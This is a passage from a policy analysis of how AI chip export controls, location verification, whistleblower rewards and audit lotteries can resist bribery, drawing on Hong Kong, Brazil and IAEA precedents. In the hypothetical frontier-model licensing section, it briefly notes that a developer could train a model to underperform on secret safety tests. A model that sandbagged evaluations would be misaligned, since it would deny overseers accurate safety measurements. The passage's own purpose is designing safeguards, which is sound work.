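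The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements. But this result comes from a model, and Feldgoise says delay measurement has "serious limitations". Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay measurement would cost under $1 million for software development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Even ten times that would be small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case.

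### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can weaken or drop its own requirement, so some members of Congress want a legal one. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November, Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

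The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that site inspections or company statements could qualify, as well as technical devices. The department would choose among them, so an industry that wanted weak checks could lobby for company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged preparations before the Supermicro inspection show why advance notice matters.

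#### Objections from industry and critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when a reporter asked about it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for newer chips, but it doesn't show that the checks work against a determined smuggler.

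The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the industry can't oppose using the technology and also complain that nobody has tested it at scale. A trial in a few high-risk countries, with published error rates, would address both sides' points better than more debate. It would also measure how much the checks delay honest buyers, since sellers worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

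Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could exploit a location feature to compromise the systems that depend on the chips. An earlier draft of the bill required the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the mechanisms created no such weaknesses, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A legal duty can't guarantee secure software, but letting outside experts inspect the code would help, and Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence as open source.

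Foreign buyers may also fear that Washington could spy on them or switch off their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning about such functions. The bill's supporters reply that it does not require a kill switch and that companies, not the government, would show where the chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private design, in which a chip measures its distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

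A harder objection is that a chip's location reveals little about who controls it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can't distinguish between the two. They can find chips that have left an approved country, but enforcing the November 2026 rule on remote access also requires honest records of who rents the chips.

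### Who controls the system

A corrupt registry administrator could hide chips at many sites, while a lying inspector can hide them only at one. If each server brought in the resale proceeds alleged in the Taiwanese case, concealing 1,000 servers could be worth up to $286 million. No government salary could deter an official from taking a bribe of that size, so the system has to prevent anyone from making an important change alone or in secret.

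Supervising the administrators is easier than supervising inspectors around the world, because there are fewer of them and a computer can record everything they do. But they must not be able to change the record or turn it off. At Madagascar's main port, customs IT staff got around the random assignment of inspectors by switching off the messages it relied on. BIS could send the Commerce Department's inspector general a copy of every registry change as it happens.

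Changes to a chip's owner or site could require matching reports from the seller and buyer, plus approval from two officials in different agencies. The officials should decide separately, to avoid the collusion that Schikora observed. An auditor could also compare the registry with factory records. If a manufacturer made 10,000 chips and the registry accounts for only 9,800, someone has to explain the other 200.

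The people who manage identity keys are just as important. Chips can create their own secret keys so that no employee holds a copy, but someone at the manufacturer still has to certify which keys belong to genuine chips. A corrupt employee could certify a key from a fake device. The manufacturer could require several people from different departments to approve each batch, and an outside auditor could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips produced.

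Avellar and Grunewald also say that landmark servers could be compromised. If several organisations ran them, a false measurement would be easier to spot because it might conflict with the others. Nvidia's current arrangement lacks this protection because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that check them. BIS could operate some landmarks itself and receive the results directly.

#### Alarms and exceptions

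Someone also has to set how long a reply can take before it triggers an alarm. In the Johor example, a threshold of 20 milliseconds would flag any reply from Shenzhen, which takes at least 26, but a threshold of 40 might not. An administrator could have an honest reason to raise the threshold, such as reducing false alarms. If the system checked 100,000 correctly located chips a day and one in a thousand replied late, it would raise about 100 false alarms daily, far more than BIS could follow up with visits.

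A better rule would require each chip to give at least one fast reply a week. A chip in Shenzhen could not do this in any number of attempts, while a chip at its declared location would usually do it within a day or two. Most remaining alarms would come from longer faults, such as power cuts. Publishing the rule, and recording who changed it and why, would make it harder to relax the threshold as a favour.

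Some chips will need exceptions to the checks because they are under repair, in storage or on a network kept off the internet for security. An official who can grant exceptions could take bribes for them, so each exception should have a written reason, an expiry date and a substitute check, such as a surprise visit. Comparing how many exceptions each official grants to similar companies could reveal favouritism.

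An alarm also has to lead to action, and BIS specialists could neglect alarms as they have neglected some bad inspection results. The system could therefore automatically notify the buyer's suppliers and suspend the buyer's pending licences until a named official lifts the hold and records the reason.

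## Records of institutions built to resist bribery

A chip registry can alert an investigator that someone has tampered with it, but the investigator must then be free to act, perhaps against a senior official. Hong Kong tried to protect that freedom by setting up an anti-corruption commission outside the police. Brazil chose which towns to audit by lottery, the United States pays whistleblowers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors who don't work for any one government. Only Brazil's lottery allows a clean comparison, between towns that were audited and towns that weren't. In the other cases, it is hard to separate the effects of an institution's design from those of the politics around it.

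### Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission

In 1973 the Hong Kong police force's own Anti-Corruption Office investigated Peter Godber, a chief superintendent, over wealth that his salary could not explain. The office gave him until 11 June to account for the money, but did not yet have enough evidence to arrest him. On 8 June he used a police airport permit to bypass immigration controls and left for England via Singapore, according to *Godber's Downfall*, published by the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC). The public was furious, and in February 1974 the government replaced the police office with ICAC. Godber was extradited to Hong Kong in 1975 and went to prison.

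Stricter laws alone had not been enough. The Hong Kong government's *ICAC* notes that bribery had been an offence since 1898, and that a 1971 reform had already added heavier penalties and stronger investigative powers. One of the reform's offences is well suited to prosecuting collusive bribes because prosecutors don't have to find the person who paid. Officials who own far more than their pay could have bought must explain where the money came from, and commit a crime if they can't. However, this puts much of the burden of proof on the accused, which American courts would probably not accept.

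ICAC's commissioner answers directly to the head of Hong Kong's government, so a police chief or department head can't call off an inquiry. ICAC needs the consent of the Secretary for Justice to prosecute bribery. It must also submit all its cases to a committee made up mostly of private citizens, according to a paper published by UNAFEI, a UN-affiliated crime prevention institute. An ICAC investigator who wanted to bury a case would have to get it past this committee, whereas Dean Bauer in Illinois could stop the inquiry into Ricardo Guzman's truck licence without asking anyone outside the office. But the head of government also appoints the committee, so the system doesn't protect investigators from the head of government.

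Hong Kong is now "one of the cleanest places in the world", according to ICAC, which has an interest in saying so. Hui (2013), in *Combating Corruption*, credits the commission with making the city's anti-corruption efforts work. Much of the law was already in place when the commission took over enforcement in 1974, which supports this view. But the best-known international ranking of corruption began only in 1995 and measures perceptions, so it can't show how far corruption fell after 1974. Hong Kong was also getting richer, which may have made petty bribes less tempting.

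The commission also needed political support, which had limits. In 1977, police officers angry about its investigations stormed its offices, and the governor responded with a partial amnesty for past corruption. The amnesty let many guilty officers go free, but it may also have saved the commission by giving thousands of police officers less reason to fight it.

#### Why copies often failed

*It takes a whole society* argues that setting up a commission like Hong Kong's ICAC without broad public support "will usually accomplish little". Aliran's *How a crooked cop scandal spawned HK’s ICAC* (2017) drew lessons from Hong Kong for Malaysia's anti-corruption commission, an example of how such commissions can fail. In 2015 the Malaysian commission was investigating money from the state fund 1MDB that had reached the prime minister, Najib Razak. Najib replaced the attorney general, and the new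 one cleared him and told the commission to close the case. Prosecutors charged Najib only after he lost the 2018 election.

Indonesia's commission, the KPK, was more successful at first and won convictions against many senior politicians. That success may have given politicians a reason to weaken it. In 2019 parliament changed the law to make its staff ordinary civil servants, and in 2021 the KPK dismissed 57 employees, including some of its best-known investigators, after they failed a civics test.

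Malaysia and Indonesia are on BIS's list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion, so American officials can't assume that a local anti-corruption agency will pursue a well-connected data centre owner. The United States has a similar weakness. The Commerce Department's inspector general, whom members of Congress asked to examine the UAE chip deal, is independent of BIS but not of the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

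### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government sends money to towns for schools, clinics and roads, and mayors have often stolen some of it. In 2003 the government began using a public draw, held alongside the national lottery, to choose which towns to audit. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns.

The design leaves few people worth bribing. Auditors get their jobs through a competitive exam and are well paid. A team of 10 to 15 spends one or two weeks in the town, which gives local officials little time to befriend them. Headquarters randomly selects the projects they examine, and auditors need permission to pursue clear evidence of corruption elsewhere. The government publishes the report online and sends it to prosecutors, the federal police and the town's legislature, so a mayor would have to silence all of them to suppress it.

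The audit lottery drew some towns more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares these towns with others in the same round that were being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the towns that had been audited before. The earlier audits are the likely cause, because both groups had the same chance of selection.

This estimate may understate the program's full effect because it measures only the effect of a past audit. Every eligible town knew about the lottery, and fear of being selected may have reduced theft everywhere, which the comparison can't detect. The chance of selection averaged only 1.3% per draw, but with about three draws a year, a mayor faced a risk of roughly one in six over a four-year term. The 2016 version of the paper by Avis, Ferraz and Finan describes an experiment in which the government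 told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them the following year. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Avis and colleagues measured corruption by counting irregularities, so mayors could also have lowered the count by hiding theft better, but the economists tested for this and found no sign of it. Audits did not reduce simple mismanagement, such as missing paperwork, which suggests that mayors were responding to the risk of punishment, not just becoming better administrators.

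#### Fear of the law

A mayor with a bad audit might lose an election, be punished by the courts or suffer a damaged reputation. Legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a conviction for corruption, became 20% more likely in a town after an audit. To separate the fear of voters from other fears, the economists modeled mayors in their first and second terms. Second-term mayors can't run again, so they have less reason to fear voters. The model attributes 94% of the fall in corruption to consequences other than losing elections, mainly legal punishment and damage to a mayor's reputation.

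The 94% figure depends on the model's assumptions and does not separate the effect of prison from that of shame. But the rise in legal action makes it plausible that mayors feared the courts. The model also suggests that harsher consequences would work better than higher pay. Making the non-electoral consequences of corruption 5% harsher would cut corruption by about 20%, while raising the value of the job by the amount the average mayor steals would cut it by only 3% among first-term mayors.

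Licensing officers and inspectors are not elected, so they resemble the mayors' staff more than the mayors. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the same audits did little about corrupt bureaucrats, even though Brazilian law provides severe penalties for them. A clerk who forged receipts may therefore keep the same job after an audit exposes the mayor. The only improvement they found was in management, and it lasted four years and was limited to very corrupt towns.

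BIS could use a lottery like Brazil's to choose closed licence files for audit. At Brazil's rate of 1.3%, a yearly draw from BIS's 30,500 applications would select about 400. If each took an auditor two days, four auditors could do the work. The auditors should come from outside BIS and send their findings to the inspector general and prosecutors, because BIS managers could otherwise ignore the results.

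### Rewards for whistleblowers

An auditor has to find evidence that an insider may already have. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can earn a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, and the study covers only frauds that came to light, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The economists found no sign that rewards led to more baseless cases. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their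 duties changed significantly.

The health care rewards come from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government. The Act rarely helps with chip smuggling, because a smuggler who breaks export rules has usually not taken public money. The SEC's scheme is closer to what chip controls would need, and Congress is considering a Senate bill modelled on it, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

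| | False Claims Act | SEC scheme | Stop Stealing our Chips Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The whistleblower, though the Justice Department can take over | The SEC | The government |
| Usual reward | 15–25% of the money recovered if the government takes over, 25–30% if not | 10–30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million | 10–30% of the fine collected |
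| Is the reward guaranteed? | Yes, if the case succeeds | Yes, if the whistleblower qualifies | No, the Commerce Secretary "may" pay it |

#### What a chip reward could do

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that several smuggling cases reported in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so one such shipment could bring a fine of $200 million and a whistleblower reward of $20 million to $60 million. A smuggler can buy one helper's silence but can't match that reward for everyone involved. The alleged plan to fill warehouses with replica servers needed about 100 people, and paying each $20 million would have cost $2 billion.

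Rewards could therefore help with collusive bribes, where immunity alone gives the briber little reason to confess. But the bill bars rewards for information obtained through a crime, which might exclude an accomplice. The bill also offers rewards for tips that lead to fines or to the seizure of goods, but its payment rules mention only fines. If the smuggler is a shell company that can't pay a fine, someone whose tip let customs seize $50 million of servers might get nothing.

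The bill restricts rewards for compliance staff, who often know the most. In general they qualify only if they believed their report was needed to prevent "significant financial harm", if the company was obstructing an investigation, or if they had reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier. These limits stop them from saving up violations to collect rewards for work they are already paid to do. But smuggling mainly harms national security rather than finances, and 120 days is a long wait when prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China in about three weeks.

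The bill would work less well against a corrupt official, because reports go to the Commerce Department, which contains BIS, and federal employees can't earn rewards for what they report as part of their duties. An officer who suspected a colleague would do better to go to the inspector general, but could not expect a reward for it.

#### False reports and retaliation

Rewards also attract false or worthless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The chip bill requires reward claimants to submit information under penalty of perjury, and lets the department bar people who repeatedly submit reports that aren't credible. BIS would have 60 days to judge whether each report was credible, so it would need more staff. In *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, IAPS expects fines to cover the programme's costs. This is plausible given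 the size of the cases, but the first fines could take years to arrive.

Under the bill, whistleblowers could report anonymously, though they might have to reveal their identity to collect a reward. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. These protections may be of little use to employees in Malaysia or Taiwan. Foreigners can earn rewards, but in 2014 a US appeals court refused to apply the SEC scheme's retaliation rules to a Taiwanese man who had worked for Siemens in China. A foreign employee would therefore risk losing their job for a reward that might come years later, if at all.

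The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (Bill Sponsor) lists no vote by the full House, and in June a congressman proposed adding the scheme to the annual defence bill. That proposal seems to have failed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act but not the whistleblower scheme.

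### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a task much like checking that a data centre still has its chips. Its inspectors work for the agency rather than the country they visit, but that country must approve each of them. Under the standard agreement, the agency sends the government an inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency can refer the matter to its governing board. Countries that have signed a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, accept an inspector automatically unless they object within three months.

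A government can use its right to reject inspectors to get rid of the best ones. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group there, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi. The agency protested but could not send them back.

Refusals would be even more useful to a smuggler who had bribed someone. Suppose BIS has ten inspectors for a region, one of them corrupt, and draws one at random for each visit. The smuggler has a 10% chance of getting the corrupt one. If the host government can refuse one inspector on the smuggler's behalf and have BIS draw again, the chance rises to 20%, and with three refusals it is 40%. BIS could avoid this by asking governments to approve the whole group once a year and then choosing from it shortly before each visit. It should also keep the inspector's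 name secret until the inspector arrives. The IAEA's standard agreement, by contrast, requires the agency to name its inspectors when it gives notice of a visit.

The IAEA depends less on any one inspector's honesty than BIS does. Its cameras and seals keep a record between visits, and laboratories elsewhere analyse the samples that inspectors collect. In 1992 this analysis showed that North Korea had not told the truth about how much plutonium it had produced. A bribed inspector could not easily have hidden that without help from the laboratories. Rehman cites nuclear inspections as an example of surprise visits. The IAEA can make some visits without warning, but it gives notice of many routine ones.

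The International Atomic Energy Agency's failures had more to do with access than with bribery. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites and later built a bomb anyway. Chip inspectors could repeat the mistake made in Iraq if they visited only the data centres listed on licences, since smugglers would keep the missing chips somewhere else.

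BIS has more power than the IAEA in one respect, because buyers want more chips. A licence can require the buyer to admit inspectors, and BIS can stop further sales if the buyer refuses. Host governments can still block a visit. Under a 2022 policy, BIS puts a company on a watch list if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and after another 60 days it starts the process of moving the company to a stricter blacklist. A smuggler could move the chips during those four months, so BIS should suspend the buyer's licences as soon as a government refuses a visit.

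## Applying the evidence to one chip shipment and one model licence

No country has combined the safeguards described so far in one system, so both cases here are invented. The first follows the US chip rules of December 2026, with safeguards added. The second assumes a law on AI models that the United States does not have.

### An order for 500 servers

A Malaysian cloud company orders 500 servers for a new data centre in Johor. Each server holds eight AI chips and costs $300,000, so the order is worth $150 million. If a smuggler could resell each server in China for $100,000 more than it cost, the rent from diverting them all would be $50 million. The buyer has no American parent company, so the seller needs a licence.

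Before applying for a licence, the seller has to confirm that the data centre is real. A sales manager could choose a friendly auditor, as allegedly happened at Supermicro. BIS could instead choose the auditor by lottery and pay a flat fee from a fund that all exporters pay into. These two measures have the best evidence of any step, because the Gujarat experiment tested them on working auditors, though only as part of a package. The auditor would also have to report the site's electrical capacity, which the power company can confirm. A $50,000 visit would add about 0.03% to the price of the order.

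At BIS, a consultant might try to steer the application to a friendly licensing officer. A random draw among the officers who know AI chips would make this harder. Records from Madagascar's main port are good evidence that brokers seek out particular inspectors and that insiders will tamper with a lottery. The inspector general's staff should therefore compare the list of draws with the list of licences issued. The draw costs little, but it may assign the application to an officer who doesn't know the buyer well instead of one who does.

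The officer could still help a bad application by keeping damaging information from the other departments. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), those departments already have trouble getting information from BIS. BIS stores its reports about foreign buyers' reliability on a classified site that few of the departments' staff can open, and the Energy Department doesn't always know that a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, where they get more information.

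Defense, Energy and State should each receive the full file and write an opinion, with reasons, before seeing the others'. Laffont and Martimort found in theoretical work that dividing supervision makes regulators harder to capture, and Schikora's laboratory experiment with pairs showed the danger of letting officials confer. Nobody has tested separate opinions on licensing staff. If each opinion takes two extra days, the three departments will together spend six more days of work on each application.

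While the application is pending, a well-connected lawyer may call a senior official. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 exporters in early 2026 by the think tank CSIS, several firms said they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to get status updates. Automatic updates, which CSIS recommends, would remove the innocent reason for such calls, and officials could log any that continued. No study has measured whether contact logs reduce corruption, but they take only minutes to fill in.

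BIS would then decide and record its reasons. Because it has to keep applications confidential, it could publish only a summary without names. Outside auditors would read the full reasons in a random sample of closed files. Brazil's audit lottery is fairly strong evidence that audits deter corruption among mayors, but weaker evidence for ordinary officials. Auditing 400 files a year would take about four people.

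After delivery, each server would have 90 days to answer a signed electronic challenge from a nearby landmark. This would expose a shipment that went to China instead, though no field test of the method has been published. Landmarks for the whole system might cost several million dollars a year.

A year later, two inspectors arrive, pick 30 servers at random and ask the buyer to switch them on. The danger now is that an inspector falsely reports that all is well. The Gujarat package is again the evidence for sending a second inspector, which might raise the cost from $20,000 to $40,000. Malaysia could refuse the visit, but in the November rule the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

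Two other safeguards apply throughout. A reward of 10 to 30% of any fine would give warehouse staff and drivers a reason to report a diversion. The evidence from corporate fraud is encouraging but not experimental, and BIS would have to sift through many worthless tips. Reviewers would also re-examine the licensing officer's past decisions if the officer later joined the seller or its law firm. Evidence on patent examiners' careers supports such a review more strongly than evidence on SEC lawyers' careers, and the prospect of review may put off some recruits.

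### The price of one inspector and of two

Under the honesty condition, the smallest bribe that would tempt the inspector who visits after a year is p/(1 − p) times what the inspector would lose if caught, where p is the chance of being caught. Suppose dismissal, prison and disgrace would be equivalent to losing $5 million, and investigators uncover one bribe in ten. If the smuggler always deals with the same inspector, the smallest tempting bribe is 0.1/0.9 × $5 million, or about $560,000, which leaves more than $49 million of the rent.

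Suppose BIS draws one inspector and the Energy Department draws another, shortly before the visit. The inspectors take separate samples and file their reports without seeing each other's. In each pool, nine inspectors in ten would refuse any bribe. An inspector who lies escapes only if the other one also lies (a 10% chance) and investigators find nothing (a 90% chance). The chance of escape is 9%, so p rises to 0.91. The price of one inspector rises to 0.91/0.09 × $5 million, or about $51 million. This is more than the whole rent, and the smuggler would still have to pay the second inspector.

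| Who controls the report | Chance of exposure | Lowest bribe | Left from the $50 million rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed inspector | 10% | $0.56 million | $49.4 million |
| Two inspectors from separate bodies | 91% | $51 million for the first alone | Nothing |
| Two inspectors with the same corrupt superior | 10% | $0.56 million, to the superior | $49.4 million |

The gain disappears if both inspectors answer to one superior who can choose them or rewrite their reports. The smuggler can then bribe the superior and ignore the inspectors. Even if the superior has twice as much to lose, the bribe is only $1.1 million.

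The second inspector should therefore come from outside the Commerce Department. In a report on firearms exports, GAO found that BIS may ask Commerce's trade promotion staff to make end-use checks, even though the same staff may earlier have introduced the exporter to the buyer. These staff also answer to the same secretary as BIS. Energy Department inspectors would share no superior with BIS except the president.

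The $51 million figure depends on most of the second body's inspectors being honest. If half were corrupt, p would be 0.55 and the price would be about $6 million, which the smuggler could easily afford. The figure also depends on keeping the two inspectors apart. If both were corrupt and each knew the other had agreed, they would cost about $1.1 million together. With one in ten inspectors corrupt, a random draw would produce two corrupt inspectors in only one of every hundred visits.

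### A licence to release a frontier model

Suppose Congress has created an agency that must approve the most capable AI models before release. A developer with revenue of $1 billion a month expects its new model to raise that by 10%, so releasing it a month earlier is worth $100 million. This is twice the rent from the servers, and a share of it would tempt an official on any plausible salary. Each month of review also costs an honest developer $100 million, so each safeguard must be worth the delay it adds.

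| Step | Corrupt act feared | Safeguard | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | The developer picks a lenient one | Lottery among approved evaluators; payment from a common fund | Strong for pollution auditors, supported by bond ratings, untested for AI | The fee, say $20 million; some evaluators will know the model type less well |
| Handing over the model | The developer submits a safer version than it will release | A separate body stores an exact copy and compares it with the released one | Mexico City's donor cars show the danger; nobody has tested the remedy | Secure storage, and one more place to steal the model from |
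| Testing | The evaluator stops early or deletes a bad result | Full log of tests; a second team repeats a fifth of them | Good for measurements, weak for judgements | About $4 million |
| Writing the report | A tester favours a possible employer | Review of past reports when a tester changes jobs; six-month ban on joining the developer | Mixed | Fewer recruits |
| Deciding | An official passes an unsafe model or holds up a rival's | Limits set before testing; logged contacts; published reasons | Mostly theory and individual cases | Staff time; some reasons must stay secret |
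| Hearing from employees | Managers hide a danger that staff know about | Rewards, and protection for staff who talk to evaluators | Moderate, from corporate fraud | A share of any fines; time spent on weak reports |
| Appeal | The developer looks for a friendlier official | One appeal, to a panel from another body, drawn by lottery | Theory only | Perhaps a month if the developer appeals |

The decision is the hardest step to protect, because two honest officials can interpret the same test results differently. The agency could narrow officials' discretion by setting limits in advance. For example, it might refuse any model that completed more than 5 of 50 simulated attacks on a power grid. An official who approved a model that completed 12 would then be breaking a written rule. But a developer could train its model to do badly on those tests, so the agency would have to keep them secret,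 and anyone who knew them could sell them to the developer.

Appeals would rarely trigger a review of model approvals obtained through bribery. A developer that is refused a licence has a strong reason to appeal, but nobody has the same reason to challenge a wrongful approval, and the public may not know there is anything to challenge. Chip licensing handles this better because a department that objects to an approval can escalate the case to a higher level.

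The model law could copy this by giving the evaluator and one other agency ten days to appeal an approval. The wait would cost the developer in this example about $33 million, even if nobody appealed. That is a lot of money for a safeguard supported only by theory, so the wait would make sense only for models close to a limit.

### Delay

Chip exporters already wait a long time for licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal year 2023. BIS points out that this is well below the legal limit of 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

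Exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, 56% said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the official average covers everything from firearms to drilling equipment, while two-thirds of the surveyed firms were in the chip industry. Firms with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports similar complaints from 31 companies that the US-China Business Council surveyed in July, though that survey has the same risk of bias.

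Staffing helps explain the delays. According to GAO, the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the applications it processed grew by 53% between 2013 and 2023. Nearly a fifth of its employees have since left, including at least 15 licensing officers, Transport Topics reports.

The new safeguards would need more people, but not many. Suppose 500 applications a year are for large orders of AI chips, and the extra written opinions add six days of work to each. That is 3,000 days of work a year, or about 14 full-time staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for $11.7 million to add 38 technical experts to licensing, or about $308,000 per position. At that rate, 14 people would cost $4.3 million.

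The wait itself would grow by less than six days, because the three departments can work at the same time. Inspections, file audits, rewards and reviews of later jobs all happen after the licence is issued, so they don't delay it. Much of the present delay may also have little to do with checking. Several firms in the CSIS survey said applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage until BIS leaders gave guidance. Enforcing the existing deadlines could save more time than the safeguards would add, provided BIS hired the extra staff.

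### Speed money and extortion

Another objection is that every additional official is another person who can demand a bribe. If each official has a 2% chance of demanding one, an exporter who deals with five officials has an almost 10% chance of facing at least one demand.

In the 1960s Nathaniel Leff and Samuel Huntington argued that such bribes, known as "speed money", could help businesses get past slow or pointless rules. A bribe might also reward an official for working faster, and the businesses that lost most from waiting would pay the most. The economist Gunnar Myrdal replied in 1968 that officials who can sell speed have a reason to create delays.

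Kaufmann and Wei (1999) used company surveys to test whether bribes save time, and found that companies that paid more bribes spent more time with officials. In their model, an official first decides how much trouble to make for each company, based on what it can afford, and the company then pays to reduce the trouble. Each bribe does save time compared with refusing to pay, but the official created the delay to be paid for reducing it.

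*Deals and Delays*, by Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, uses World Bank surveys to compare how long companies waited for specific services. Companies that faced bribe demands, or expected to have to pay bribes, waited about 1.5 times as long as other companies for a construction permit, operating licence or electrical connection. They took 1.2 times as long to clear customs when exporting and 1.4 times when importing. The pattern held when the economists compared different applications by the same company, so it doesn't just reflect badly run companies. Bribes didn't seem to speed up services in countries with heavier regulation either.

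These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that bribes generally save time. They do not prove that corruption causes delay, because a complicated application may both take longer and give officials more chances to ask for money. But they suggest that extra steps could do real harm if each reviewer could delay a licence alone.

The design for chip shipments can reduce this danger by letting extra reviewers raise problems but not pause the deadline. When an officer misses a deadline, the computer should pass the case to another officer chosen at random. The first officer could then sell an applicant relief from a few weeks' delay at most. Reassignment would also stop a bribed reviewer from helping a smuggler by letting the 30-day deadline pass, though the new officer would have to repeat some of the reading.

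Random assignment would also give exporters less reason to fear retaliation for reporting extortion, because a different official would probably handle their next application.

### Too few experts to rotate

Assigning officers by lottery offers little protection when only a few people can do the work. BIS has 25 enforcement officials overseas. Officers stationed abroad made about 1,600 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, or about 65 each if those 25 did them all. If three of them covered Southeast Asia and one of the three was corrupt, a smuggler there would have a one-in-three chance of getting that officer.

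Kessler wants to increase the number of officers overseas to 65. If they were spread in the same way, the region would have about eight officers and the chance would fall to one in eight. The same budget request would raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions, an increase of about $480,000 per position. At that average, the 40 new overseas posts would cost around $19 million a year, and probably more because foreign postings are expensive.

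Adding a second agency would achieve more than enlarging the first. If one of three BIS officers and one in ten Energy Department inspectors were corrupt, a random pair with one person from each agency would both be corrupt on only one visit in thirty, on average. The Energy Department inspectors would choose servers, have them switched on and record the replies, so they would not need to be experts in export law.

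Licensing officers and AI evaluators are harder to replace because their work depends more on judgement. An agency with six qualified people could still draw two for each case, but a company would soon know all six. With so few people, a complete record of the evidence probably matters more than rotation, because it lets an outsider review the work later. The agency could also have its experts design the tests and train a larger group of technicians to run them.

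### An agency head who can override everyone

The most serious objection is that a senior official could override all these safeguards with one decision. BIS rules give the under secretary a role in settling appeals but don't define one in ordinary licensing. Transport Topics reports that Kessler can block any licence through a computer system, and that Lutnick often demands to make the final decision. A person familiar with the bureau disputed the account of Lutnick's involvement. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Kessler was personally reviewing applications and whether the committees that settle disputes between departments were still meeting regularly.

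Agreement between departments does not always bind BIS either. Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed them. The officials found out only when they looked up old licences as precedents. BIS said it had removed conditions from five because they repeated the exporter's existing promises or did not apply to the sale, and that it had imposed conditions on the other two. These may have been good reasons, but a bribed official could have removed a condition in the same way without the other departments noticing. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before removing conditions.

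In the Megaspeed case, other departments apparently knew about the problem but could not act. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company on an export control list for months, but that Commerce was in charge. Having several honest departments offers little protection if the one in charge can delay indefinitely.

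One argument for letting an agency head intervene is that the head can stop a corrupt officer's approval, a safeguard that a complete ban on overrides would remove. Kessler told Congress that BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licences before he took over. Voters can also hold a government responsible for its political appointees more easily than for its career staff.

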